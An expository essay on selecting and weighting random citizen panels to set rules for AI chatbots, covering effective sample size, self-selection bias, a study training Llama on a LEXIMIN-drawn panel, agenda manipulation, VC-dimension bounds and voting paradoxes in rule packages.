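Suppose a pool of 100 raters has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, while the population is 40% graduates. To match the population, each graduate's vote gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each non-graduate's vote gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted votes have the right educational mix, but they depend heavily on the 20 non-graduates, so the result will be skewed if those 20 happen to differ from other non-graduates.

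To measure this loss, take the variance of the weighted share of votes for a rule. With weights w that are unrelated to people's answers, it is

p(1 − p) × Σw² / (Σw)²,

where Σ means adding up over all raters. A random panel of k people with equal votes has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The two are equal when

k = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is the effective number of raters. In the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 200, so the effective number is 10,000/200, or 50. Weighting has cost the developer half its raters.

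Whether weighting is worthwhile depends on the rule. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates want a rule. Support is then 48% in the population but 56% in the pool. With equal votes, the pool would accept the rule about 89% of the time, even though most of the population doesn't want it. With weights, it would do so about 39% of the time, which is much better but still poor, because 50 raters are too few to detect such a narrow majority reliably. If graduates and non-graduates supported the rule at the same rate, there would be no bias to remove, and weighting would only add noise.

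Quotas lose even more precision than weighting here. A panel with 60% non-graduates can have at most 33 members, because the pool contains only 20 non-graduates. The weighted pool has an effective sample size of 50.

The formula covers only the noise that unequal weights add. Any bias that remains after weighting lowers the effective number of raters further. If support for an evenly divided rule were still off by 5 percentage points because of bias, the 50 effective raters in the example would estimate it about as accurately as 33 randomly drawn people.

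### When the chosen traits miss the reason people volunteer

The following example has 10,000 people, half of them graduates. All AI enthusiasts want a certain permissive rule, and nobody else does. Whatever their education, 6% of enthusiasts volunteer as raters, compared with 2% of other people.

| Group | People | Want the rule | Volunteers | Volunteers who want the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
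| Graduates | 5,000 | 3,000 (60%) | 220 | 180 (82%) |
| Non-graduates | 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 140 | 60 (43%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) | 360 | 240 (67%) |

The rule has 40% support in the population and 67% in the pool. Graduates are overrepresented among the volunteers, so a developer sets quotas that make half the panel graduates. The expected support on that panel is the average of 82% among graduates and 43% among non-graduates, or 62%. The quotas remove about 4 of the 27 points of bias, the part that comes from having too many graduates. The rest comes from the excess of enthusiasts within each educational group, which quotas on education can't correct, so a large panel would still accept a rule that most people reject.

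Weighting by education gives the same 62%. So does estimating each person's chance of volunteering from their education, because that method assigns the same chance to keen and reluctant graduates. A quota on enthusiasm would remove all the bias in this example, but the developer would have to know how common enthusiasts are in the population, and there is no official count of them.

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether quotas on some traits help to balance another. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as the pool, drew panels of 40 with LEXIMIN, and calculated how many seats, on average, would have to go to different people for a panel to match the pool's levels of climate concern. The average was 3.8 seats both for purely random panels and for panels with quotas on seven demographic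 traits. Adding a quota on party reduced the average to 3.6, and adding one on climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4. Party was only moderately related to climate concern, with an association of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kalayci and colleagues compared their panels with the pool itself, so there was no self-selection to correct. Their experiment measures how well quotas reduce chance imbalances, but it provides little evidence about pools whose members volunteered because of their views. It still gives a reason not to rely on demographic traits to balance opinions. When the same respondents chose between pairs of imaginary assembly members, sharing a party or a level of climate concern with a member mattered more to them than sharing any demographic trait.

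### Training a chatbot on a balanced panel

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied both quotas and weights to the raters whose preferences trained a language model. The study used PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot responses and described themselves. The dataset yielded 57,750 pairs of responses from 1,394 raters, with the rater preferring one response in each pair.

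Sana and colleagues set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members. They drew one such panel with LEXIMIN and trained a model only on its members' preferences. They trained a second model on all the raters, weighting each by their chance of selection in the LEXIMIN lottery. They trained a third on the full pool without weights, and a fourth on a subset of 230 raters that PRISM marks as representative of the United States.

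All four started from the same version of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. Sana and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training method, direct preference optimization, makes preferred responses more likely without a separate reward model.

The test used the 75 principles of the public constitution from Anthropic's experiment with about a thousand Americans. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the answers of the four trained models and the untrained one. It ranked the answers to each question five times, in a different order each time, for a total of 15,000 rankings. The table shows the results for the largest models, with 4 points for each first place and none for each last place. The number of passes through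 the data follows from the published training settings.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the model trained on the unweighted pool, the panel's model won 61.8% of the time and the weighted pool's model won 52.0%. The panel's model also beat the US subset's model, 57.6% to 42.4%. The order was the same at all three model sizes. Sana and colleagues report that the benefit grows with model size. That is true of the weights, but the panel's lead over the unweighted pool did not grow steadily. It was 0.49 points for the smallest model, 0.56 for the middle one and 0.53 for the largest.

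Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing demographic balance makes a model's behaviour better reflect the values of a representative public, but something other than balance probably accounts for much of the panel's lead over the weighted pool. Training minimises a measure of how badly the model fits the raters' preferences. They prove that this measure, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, is the same for a panel as for the weighted pool. Both methods therefore aim at the same demographic balance, although that doesn't guarantee equally good models. The weighted pool should also be less noisy. The selection chances add up to 145 and none exceeds 1, so their squares add up to at most 145, and the effective number of raters is at least 145. If balance produced the gain, weighting should have produced most of it too, but the model trained with weights won only 2 points more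 than half of the comparisons, against nearly 12 for the panel.

Repetition is an obvious possible explanation. Every model received 3,538 training updates, but the panel had only a tenth of the data, so its model saw each pair about ten times as often. The ranking in the table matches the number of passes through the data, and the two models that made two passes each scored almost the same. The small difference between those two may not come from balance, because the weighted version gave each rater equal influence before applying the weights, while the unweighted version gave more influence to raters who supplied more pairs.

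Sana and colleagues considered whether the smaller datasets had simply changed their models more. The panel's model and the US subset's model had moved further from their starting points than the others, so the researchers retrained them with only 2,200 and 2,100 updates respectively, which made the sizes of the changes about equal. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the panel's lead over the unweighted pool shrank only from 0.53 to 0.50 points. This is good evidence against the idea that larger changes alone explain the result. But the panel's model still went through its data more than 12 times, compared with twice for the full pool's model, so repetition remains a possible explanation.

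The result may also be due to luck, since the 145 people on the panel may have been unusually careful raters or had unusually useful conversations. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, and they report no comparison with 145 raters picked at random from the same pool. Their confidence interval for the 61.8%, which runs from 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects only variation between questions, not between panels. They also never varied the panel size, k, so the study provides no evidence on whether 145 raters are too few or more than necessary.

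It is also unclear whom the panel represented. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. Sana and colleagues call this a practical compromise, since the quotas would have been harder to meet with American raters alone. But a British rater of the right age, religion and education may not be a good stand-in for an American one. PRISM's US subset clearly lost to this mostly non-US panel, which suggests that matching the American public was not the key to following rules that Americans had chosen.

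Using GPT-5.2 as the judge adds some uncertainty. Its five rankings of the same answers agreed well with each other, so it was consistent, but Americans might have ranked them differently. A model that had only learned to write clearer answers might also have scored well on many of the 75 principles.

A better experiment would train models on perhaps ten LEXIMIN panels and ten random groups of 145 raters from the same pool, with equal numbers of pairs and passes. If the models trained on the balanced panels still did better, balance would be the most likely explanation. Repeating the experiment with 50 or 100 raters would then show how the benefit depends on the panel size k.

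## Rules that are not fixed in advance

Developers cannot list every rule they will need before they draw a panel. Once a chatbot can remember past conversations or send emails, it needs rules that panel members chosen a year earlier had not considered. The theorem on random panels also covers rules that arise after the panel is drawn. One example from Meir and colleagues is a committee of academics that has to decide whether to hold a workshop online because of a pandemic. But the guarantee fails if someone chooses the rules based on who is on the panel or how its members vote.

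### Unforeseen rules and chosen rules

We can picture the population as a table with a row for each person and a column for every rule that could ever come up. The panel is a random draw of k rows. If a new product later makes one of the columns relevant, that happens independently of which rows were drawn. The chance that the population's minority on that rule forms a majority on the panel is therefore the same as if the rule had been chosen before the draw.

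Now suppose that the k members, once they have met, propose that the chatbot answer their own requests before everyone else's. All k members want this rule and the other n − k people do not. The panel adopts it unanimously, which leaves n − k people with a decision they did not want. A vote by everyone would have rejected it and disappointed only the k members, as long as they are less than half the population. The social-cost ratio is

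(n − k) / k.

For a panel of 100 in a town of 10,000, the ratio is 99. Rules fixed beforehand can do as much damage if the draw is extremely unlucky, but a rule written after the draw does it every time. If someone had named 100 people before the draw and proposed the same privilege for them, on average one of them would have been on the panel, and the panel would almost certainly have rejected the rule.

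The ratio also grows with the population, from 99 in the town to 9,999 in a city of a million. A larger panel helps very little, since it must include about 48% of the population to bring the ratio down to 1.1.

This can go wrong even if the members aren't selfish. A random panel of 101 has a 2.1% chance of approving a rule that only 40% of the population wants. Out of 1,000 unrelated proposals of this kind, it would approve about 21. Someone who knew the members' views could put only those 21 on the agenda. The panel would pass them all, and each would disappoint 60% of the population, whereas rejecting it would disappoint 40%. The ratio for that agenda is 1.5, compared with 1.01 for an agenda drawn up without knowledge of the panel.

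An agenda can also be slanted without anyone looking at the panel. A developer might ask about a chatbot's tone and never about what it does with people's data. A random panel would still vote on tone much as the population would, so the theorem holds for the questions on the list. A referendum on the same questions would also leave out data use. The social-cost ratio only compares the panel with a vote by everyone on the same rules, so it can't show whether those were the right rules to ask about.

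### Drafting, wording and drift

In practice, panels influence their agendas in milder ways. Members often write proposals themselves, as participants did in Anthropic's study. An author will nearly always vote for their own proposal, so one of the k votes is no longer random. If 40% of the population wants the rule, the chance that a panel of 11 approves it rises from 25% to 37%. On a panel of 101, the chance rises only from 2.1% to 2.7% with one author, but to about 19% if ten members write the proposal together.

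These figures assume that the panel members who propose rules don't know what the rest of the panel thinks. If they ask around first and propose only rules that are likely to pass, their choice of rules depends on the panel's views, and the errors can be much larger.

Organisers can have a similar effect through how they choose the wording. Suppose they try out 20 versions of a rule, each on a different random group of 100 raters, and keep the version with the most support. If 45% of the population supports the rule however it is worded, the highest of the 20 results will be about 54% on average. The organisers would report a majority that does not exist, even if they acted in good faith.

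A panel that stays in place for years can also become less representative of the public, because its members learn about AI while the public's views change for other reasons. Even a short exercise can change people's minds. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, asked people before and after online discussions whether the public had useful insights for guiding AI assistants. The share who said yes rose every time.

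Drift has the same effect as drawing raters from a skewed pool, and regularly replacing members limits it. If each year of service moves support for a rule by 2 points, and members serve for three years with a third of them leaving each year, the average gap stays at about 3 points. That would cap a large panel's worst-case ratio at about 1.13. Replacement also makes a panel's voting record less useful to people who write proposals, who could otherwise use it to see which unusual proposals the panel is likely to accept.

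### A limited list of candidates

One protection is to list the candidate rules before drawing the panel and allow no others. People may then choose any rules from the list, even after seeing the votes. The formula for many rules at once still applies, because it keeps the panel's support close to the population's on every listed rule, including those chosen.

The number of raters needed grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of candidates. The table gives the panel size that keeps every candidate's support on the panel within 10 percentage points of its support in the population, with a 5% chance of failure.

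| Candidate rules | Raters by the formula |
|---|---|
| 75 | 401 |
| 1,000 | 530 |
| 1 million | 876 |
| 1 billion | 1,221 |
| Every sequence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 9,395 |

The last row shows that the logarithm keeps the required panel small even when there are very many possible rules. With fewer than 10,000 raters, a developer could let anyone propose any 20-word rule after the panel is drawn, and every proposal with more than 60% support on the panel would very probably have a majority in the population.

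But a rule must not contain the phrase "the members of this panel". That phrase refers to different people after each draw, so a rule containing it does not correspond to one fixed column of the table. A fixed list would have to include a separate rule for each possible panel. In the town of 10,000, the number of possible panels of 100 has 242 digits. For a list that long, the formula gives a required panel size of about 28,000, nearly three times the town's population.

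### Few ways to divide people

Even an unlimited supply of rules does little harm if they all divide people in much the same way. Suppose that every rule has the form "the chatbot may be blunt up to level t", where t can be any number, and that each person has a maximum level they will tolerate. There are infinitely many such rules, but if Ada tolerates less bluntness than Bram, Bram will support every rule that Ada supports.

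The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how freely a collection of rules can divide people into supporters and opponents. A collection shatters a group of people if, for every possible way of splitting the group into supporters and opponents, some rule in the collection produces that split. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the collection shatters.

The bluntness rules have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter any one person who tolerates some levels and not others, because that person supports some of the rules and opposes others. They cannot shatter Ada and Bram, because Ada supports no rule that Bram opposes. If the rules instead set a range, such as "bluntness must stay between 3 and 5", and people support any range that contains their ideal level, the dimension is 2. Such rules can split any two people with different ideals in all four ways, but they cannot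 shatter three people, because no range includes the two outer ideals while leaving out the middle one.

A low dimension helps because it limits how many different voting patterns can appear on a panel. A hundred members could vote on a rule in about 10³⁰ different ways. But if we line them up by tolerance, each bluntness rule splits the line at a single point, so there are at most 101 patterns. The number of possible patterns roughly takes the place of m in the formula.

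For the bluntness rules, an exact result by Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that 185 raters keep the panel within 10 points of the population on all levels at once, with a 5% chance of failure. That is no more than Hoeffding's inequality requires for a single rule. For ranges, the error can be twice as large, so the same accuracy takes 738 raters. In general, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

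Rules that favour k named people have a dimension of k in a large population. If k grows in proportion to the panel, a larger panel faces a more flexible set of rules and is never large enough. Nobody knows the dimension of realistic rules for AI. If people's answers depended on five underlying attitudes, and each rule weighted those attitudes differently and set its own threshold for support, the dimension would be at most six. That may be a fair description of rules about tone or caution, but it would not cover a rule that singles out particular people or professions for reasons unrelated to those attitudes.

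### Learning from pairs of people and questions

Qiu applies the VC dimension to complete rulebooks, each of which gives a yes-or-no answer to every question that might arise. The developer has to pick one rulebook from a collection of permitted ones. The data are N votes. Each vote is collected by drawing a question at random and then a random person's answer to it, so most people never see most questions.

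A rulebook's sample score is the share of the N votes that it agrees with. Its population score is the share of people who agree with it on an average question, with important questions counting for more. Qiu's theorem says that the two scores differ by at most ε for every permitted rulebook at once, except with probability δ, if

N ≥ (c/ε²) × d × (ln d + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

Here d is the VC dimension of the collection of rulebooks and c is a constant that Qiu leaves unspecified. The guarantee has to cover every rulebook because the developer chooses the winner for its fit with the sampled votes, which inflates the winner's score on that sample. This is called overfitting. Qiu compares it to candidates who tailor their message to a few prominent issues, so voters must watch more debates to find out whom they really agree with.

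The rulebook with the best sample score therefore has a population score at most 2ε below the highest population score of any rulebook. Its sample score may be up to ε too high, and the sample score of the truly best rulebook may be up to ε too low.

If there are m yes-or-no rules and the developer may combine them freely, d equals m, so the total number of votes must grow slightly faster than the number of rules. The developer needs far fewer votes when only a few rulebooks are permitted. For a choice among 16, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1,300 votes for an error of 5 points and a failure chance of 5%, even if the rulebooks answer a million questions, most of which would receive no vote. For a similar reason, a chatbot can be trained on comparisons of answers that only a few raters saw. However, a model with billions of parameters can produce so many different rulebooks that the theorem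 is unlikely to give a useful number.

The theorem also assumes that the sample contains questions in proportion to their importance. If it doesn't, more votes won't correct the result. The following example compares two rulebooks on everyday and medical questions. The two kinds matter equally, but only a tenth of the sampled questions are medical.

| Rulebook | People who agree, everyday questions | People who agree, medical questions | Score in the sample | Score by importance |
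|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 83.5% | 77.5% |

The developer would choose A, even though most people reject it on medical questions. Requests from a chatbot's logs would show how often each kind of question arises, but a rare question about suicide risk may matter more than thousands of questions about recipes.

Each vote must also be a separate random draw. The raters behind the HH dataset each made many comparisons, so if their tastes are consistent, the dataset is equivalent to far fewer separate votes than it has comparisons.

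### One panel to draft and another to vote

A simpler remedy works for any rules. One panel drafts the rules, and organisers then draw a fresh panel from the whole population to vote on them. The list is fixed before the second draw, so the theorem applies in full. A first panel could propose to put its own members at the front of the queue, but in the town of 10,000, a second panel of 100 would contain about one of them and would reject the proposal. The organisers can include the drafters in the second draw, provided the drafters have no better chance of selection than anyone else.

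Researchers do much the same when they test an AI model on data they kept out of its training. The second panel can be fairly small because it only has to be accurate on the final list. For 15 rules, 320 raters are enough to be accurate to within 10 points with a 5% chance of failure, compared with the 9,395 needed to cover every possible 20-word rule.

The protection weakens if the organisers revise a rejected rule and bring it back to the same panel. If they learn only that the rule failed, each new attempt counts as one more rule on the list, which weakens the protection only slightly. If they see the detailed results, they can adapt the wording to that panel's members, so they should draw a new panel for the next vote.

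A second panel can reject a bad rule, but it can only vote on rules that someone has drafted. Drafting therefore benefits from a large panel for a different reason than voting does. A larger drafting panel is more likely to include someone who would think of a rare good idea. If one person in a hundred would think of a particular idea, a panel of 40 has a 33% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 250 has a 92% chance.

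### Three policies for AI assistants

Konya and colleagues came close to this arrangement. They developed guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts, and ran the whole process separately for each topic. Each run took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people. A recruitment platform balanced the participants to match the US census.

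In the first round, 200 to 300 participants learned about the topic, wrote answers to open questions and voted on each other's answers. No participant could read every answer, so a statistical model estimated how each would have voted on the rest. To find answers with support across the whole public, the organisers scored each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least, so an answer with 90% support among Democrats and 40% among Republicans scored no more than 40%.

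GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the organisers chose 7 to 15 of them. Experts suggested changes. Doctors, for example, wanted more guidance on which medical sources to trust, and the organisers added a clause that ranks guidelines from medical societies above single trials and doctors' opinions. In a second round, the public gave more feedback and arguments for and against the policy.

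In the final round, about 1,000 people read those arguments and voted on each clause and on the whole policy. Support was 75% for the medical policy, 78% for the vaccine policy and 81% for the war policy. No demographic group's support fell below 70%, and support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%.

The final vote matters because the earlier rounds selected ideas that were popular with particular participants. About 90% of recruits completed each round, which leaves roughly 900 voters. If they were a random draw, there would be a 95% chance that the panel's support for all 15 clauses on a list was within 6 points of the population's. Within that margin, even the clause with 63% support would have a majority in the population. However, the vote doesn't correct for any bias in recruitment.

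The organisers' choice of clauses is harder to check. Konya and colleagues list it among the limitations, along with the choice of questions, teaching materials and experts, whom they found through their own contacts. The final voters could say whether they liked the clauses they were shown, but not whether they would have preferred one of the two dozen or so that the organisers had dropped. Voting on all 40 drafts would have widened the margin of error only from 6 to 6.4 points, though it would have taken more of the participants' time.

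### Rules inferred from rankings

In its August 2025 study, OpenAI gave participants much less control over the rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts that the company had selected. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. They did not read or vote on the Model Spec.

OpenAI compared the participants' views with the Spec by having a model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political and sexual content and on criticism of conspiracy theories.

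The 80% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of support for the Spec. OpenAI deliberately chose prompts where people might reasonably disagree, and it acknowledges that this choice shaped the feedback. Agreement could well be higher on ordinary requests. OpenAI also notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the model's reading of the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's text.

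OpenAI then used the disagreements to write changes to the Spec in two ways. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that improved agreement with the participants' rankings. As OpenAI describes it, the second method used the participants' answers both to find changes and to test them, which risks overfitting. OpenAI could have tested the changes better by setting aside some participants' rankings until the changes were ready.

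Nobody asked the thousand participants about the final changes, so k for those rules was zero. OpenAI says that to find out whether it had understood people correctly, it would have to ask them about the proposed changes and their effects on the model. A few hundred new raters could have voted on a short list of changes. That vote would not have replaced the company's internal review, which also considered risks that individual rankings could not reveal, such as the use of chatbots for mass manipulation.

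### Values and the cases nobody listed

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

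*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, despite the change, most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with some firm limits. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users essentially unchanged. A panel could still vote on the limits and defaults much as before.

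A vote on the values themselves would settle much less. Few people would disagree with any of the five, as Mowshowitz points out, but the values often conflict. Someone with a serious illness may ask a chatbot about their chances of survival and seem to hope for reassurance. Honesty and care could then require different answers, and a panel that unanimously approved both values would not have decided which answer to give. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases.

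The gap can be large even when the panel votes perfectly. Suppose 95% of the population approves of every value, but opinion splits 60–40 on each case where values conflict. If the model's decisions in those cases are unrelated to what the majority wants, they disappoint half the population on average, while following the majority would disappoint 40%. The social-cost ratio is therefore 1.25 for the cases, even though it is 1 for the vote on values.

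OpenAI recognised this problem before the reorganisation. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide where all the limits lie and people would have no way to debate them. The article compares the Spec to a constitution, which also needs rulings on particular cases. OpenAI's testing supports the comparison. In theory the Spec is enough for one model to grade another's answers, but OpenAI found the grading more accurate with a short note on what counts as compliance in each case.

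Random panels could contribute to such rulings without anyone listing the cases beforehand. A developer could take a random sample of real requests, with users' permission, and show each request and the model's answer to a different randomly drawn person. With 738 judgements, the measured approval rate would have at least a 95% chance of being within 5 percentage points of the true rate. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality for a single rulebook, the one the model in effect applies. To test whether people approve of the model's decisions where values conflict, the developer could sample only those cases.

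A general sample would probably miss rare dangers. A situation that arises once in 10,000 requests has about a 7% chance of appearing in a sample of 738, so the developer would have to search for such cases separately. The developer would also have to repeat the exercise for each new model, because a new model may apply the same five values differently.

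## Rules that depend on one another or have more than two options

Some people want a chatbot to remember past conversations, but only if they can delete what it remembers. They cannot say yes or no to a rule about memory until they know whether the rule about deletion is accepted. A person's preferences are separable if, for every rule, the person wants it accepted or wants it rejected regardless of what happens to the others. The bound for a random panel requires separable preferences. When rules depend on one another, voting on them one at a time can give a bad result even if the whole population votes, and a random panel will reproduce that result.

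### Majorities that contradict each other

Three people vote on three rules for a chatbot. The third rule combines the first two, so anyone who accepts both must also accept the third.

| Person | Answer health questions in full | Do not check age | Answer health questions in full without an age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | yes | yes | yes |
| Goran | yes | no | no |
| Hana | no | yes | no |
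| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers contradict one another, even though each person's answers are consistent. Nobody could build a chatbot that answers health questions in full and never checks age, but doesn't do both.

This problem is called the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with a court of three judges. Two find that a contract existed and two find that the defendant's behaviour would breach it, but only one finds both. The defendant is liable if the court votes on each premise separately, but not if it votes directly on liability. In another example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that they can bear the loss. Yet all three employees oppose the sacrifice, because each rejects one premise.

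Adding raters makes the contradiction more likely. Suppose one third of the population thinks like Farah, one third like Goran and one third like Hana. One random person always gives consistent answers, but a random panel contradicts itself 22% of the time with three members, 63% with 11 and 99.9% with 101. The panel of 101 has the best social-cost ratio of these because it almost always decides as the whole population would. The population's decisions leave the average person with one unwanted decision, the lowest possible number, but they cannot all be carried out together. The best consistent set of decisions leaves the average person with 1.33.

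Changing the voting threshold would not solve the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure always produces a complete and consistent set of decisions if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, treats people alike, and decides every proposition by the same method, using only the votes on that proposition.

One solution is to vote on only some of the rules and derive the rest. If the three people vote on the first two rules, the chatbot answers in full without an age check, which two of them oppose. If they vote on the first and third, it answers in full but checks age. If they vote on the second and third, it doesn't check age and gives restricted answers. Whoever chooses which rules are voted on therefore chooses the outcome. The same can happen over time without anyone intending it, because earlier decisions limit later ones. List and Pettit describe a party that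 promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must then make its September decision on other spending consistent with both promises.

The contradiction cannot arise if people can be lined up so that, on every rule, all the supporters stand on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of voters, the person in the middle is then on the winning side of every vote, so the results match that person's views, which are consistent. Rules about how blunt a chatbot may be meet this condition, since people can be lined up by how much bluntness they tolerate. Any panel drawn from such a population can be lined up in the same way, so an odd-sized panel also avoids the contradiction.

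### Packages that nobody chose

Even when every combination of rules is feasible, separate votes can produce a combination that nobody wants. For example, suppose three people vote separately on whether an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user, may read the user's private files, read web pages and send messages. Each person wants a different two of the three permissions. All of them think granting all three is the worst outcome, because a malicious web page could then trick the agent into sending private files to a stranger. If each person votes for the two they want, every permission passes by 2 to 1 and the agent gets all three.

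In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) study cases in which the winning combination receives the fewest votes of all combinations. It can even be the opposite of the most popular one. In one of their examples, eleven people vote on four matters. Three people reject all four. The other eight each support three and reject one, with two of the eight rejecting each matter. All four pass by 6 to 5, although nobody voted for all four and the most common choice was to reject them all.

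The same thing happened in Los Angeles County in 1990, where Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots. No voter was on the winning side of all 28 statewide propositions, which is unsurprising because there are about 268 million ways to answer yes or no to 28 questions. Three environmental bond measures on the same ballot are a better example. Majorities accepted two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of voters had chosen that combination. By comparison, 26% had voted for all three and 25% for none.

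Brams and colleagues point out that a combination may still be a good compromise even if it is nobody's first choice. If the three people were voting on unrelated matters of style instead of permissions, accepting all three rules would leave each of them with just one unwanted decision. Brams and colleagues also show that voting rule by rule amounts to scoring whole packages. Each ballot gives a package one point for every rule on which they agree and takes away one for every rule on which they differ. This score is a reasonable measure of what people want if every difference from their favourite package makes things worse by the same amount, but that assumption is badly wrong for the agent's permissions.

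Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, describe how majority voting on each rule can go wrong when preferences are not separable. It can select a package that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other package, or one that everybody likes least. Larger panels are again more likely to make the mistake. If a third of the population favours each of the three possible pairs of permissions, the chance that a random panel grants all three permissions rises from 22% with three members to 99.9% with 101, the same as the chance of a contradiction in the health example.

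Voting in sequence helps, because members who know that two permissions have already passed will all reject the last one. According to Lacy and Niou, sequential voting prevents a group from choosing a package that everyone likes least. The order of the votes still matters, because the agent is denied whichever permission comes last.

### Three options instead of two

A similar problem arises when a question has three options. Suppose a chatbot's default tone can be formal, neutral or casual. One person ranks them in that order, another prefers neutral, then casual, then formal, and a third prefers casual, then formal, then neutral. Formal beats neutral by 2 to 1, neutral beats casual by 2 to 1, and casual beats formal by 2 to 1, so no option beats both of the others.

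Brams and colleagues show that the paradox of voting, a much older puzzle, is a special case of theirs. We can treat "formal is better than neutral", "neutral is better than casual" and "casual is better than formal" as three yes-or-no statements. Each person accepts two of them, but all three pass, forming a circle that nobody believes in.

The difficulty remains with random sampling. Qiu considers methods that decide from a random sample of answers to questions with three or more options. If any combination of rankings is a permitted outcome, no such method satisfies probabilistic versions of three conditions: respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two options without regard to the others, and converging as the sample grows. A developer can still ask people to score the options, then choose those with the highest average. Under Qiu's bound, the number of votes sufficient for a given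 accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of options per question, so going from two options to four raises that number about fourfold.

### Choosing among whole packages

A panel can avoid both contradictions and unwanted combinations by choosing among whole packages of rules. Caragiannis and colleagues analyse such choices like decisions about where to put a library. People and options are points in a space, and the farther an option is from a person, the less it suits them. The panel picks the option closest to its members overall. The social-cost ratio is that option's expected total distance from the whole population, divided by the smallest total possible.

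If a lottery gives everyone the same chance of a seat, its ratio is at most 3 − 2k/n, however many options there are. Let B be the best option for the population and A the panel's choice. The panel's members are on average at least as close to A as to B. Since a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality), the distance between A and B is at most twice the members' average distance to B. For the same reason, the distance from someone outside the panel to A is at most their distance to B plus the distance between B and A. Because everyone has the same chance of a seat, the members' average distance to B is expected to equal the population's. Averaged over all outsiders and all draws, the distance to A is therefore at most about three times the population's average distance to B.

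By this argument, even one randomly chosen person has a ratio below 3. A panel chosen without a lottery can't guarantee a ratio that low unless it includes at least a quarter of the population. Caragiannis and colleagues construct a case in which two options are almost equally far from the panel's members, who pick the slightly closer one. Everyone else is nearly five times as far from that option as from the other. With a hand-picked panel of 100 in a town of 10,000, the ratio is about 4.88, and it approaches 5 as the population grows.

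Equal chances alone don't guarantee a ratio much below 2, though. If a lottery seats everyone from one of two equal camps, like the coin toss between two towns, the ratio can be almost 2 even though half the population is on the panel. A fully random draw does much better. With m options (m counts options here, not rules), the ratio is at most 1 + ε if the panel size is of the order of

ln(m/ε) / ε².

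The proof puts an upper limit on the chance that the panel prefers any given inferior option to the best one, then adds up these limits over all the options, which produces the logarithm. Terrible options need a separate argument, because even a small chance of choosing one could greatly raise the expected cost. A panel can choose an option at least 73 times as costly as the best one only if at least a third of its members come from a group unusually far from the best option. That group makes up at most one in 18 of the population, so the chance that it fills a third of the panel quickly becomes very small as the panel grows.

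Caragiannis and colleagues tested panels of 1 to 40 people on two real surveys, one of 32,561 Americans from 1994 and one of 2,498 Austrians from 2018. They calculated distances between people from demographic traits such as sex and education, with each trait weighted at random. The options were the people themselves, so each panel picked the person closest to its members overall. For each survey, they used 10 sets of weights and drew 50 panels per set. The average ratio fell quickly towards 1 as the panels grew, and faster for the Austrian survey. They attribute this difference to the larger number of options in the American data. But for an ε of 0.1, by their formula the American survey should need only about 25% more panel members, so other differences between the surveys may also have mattered.

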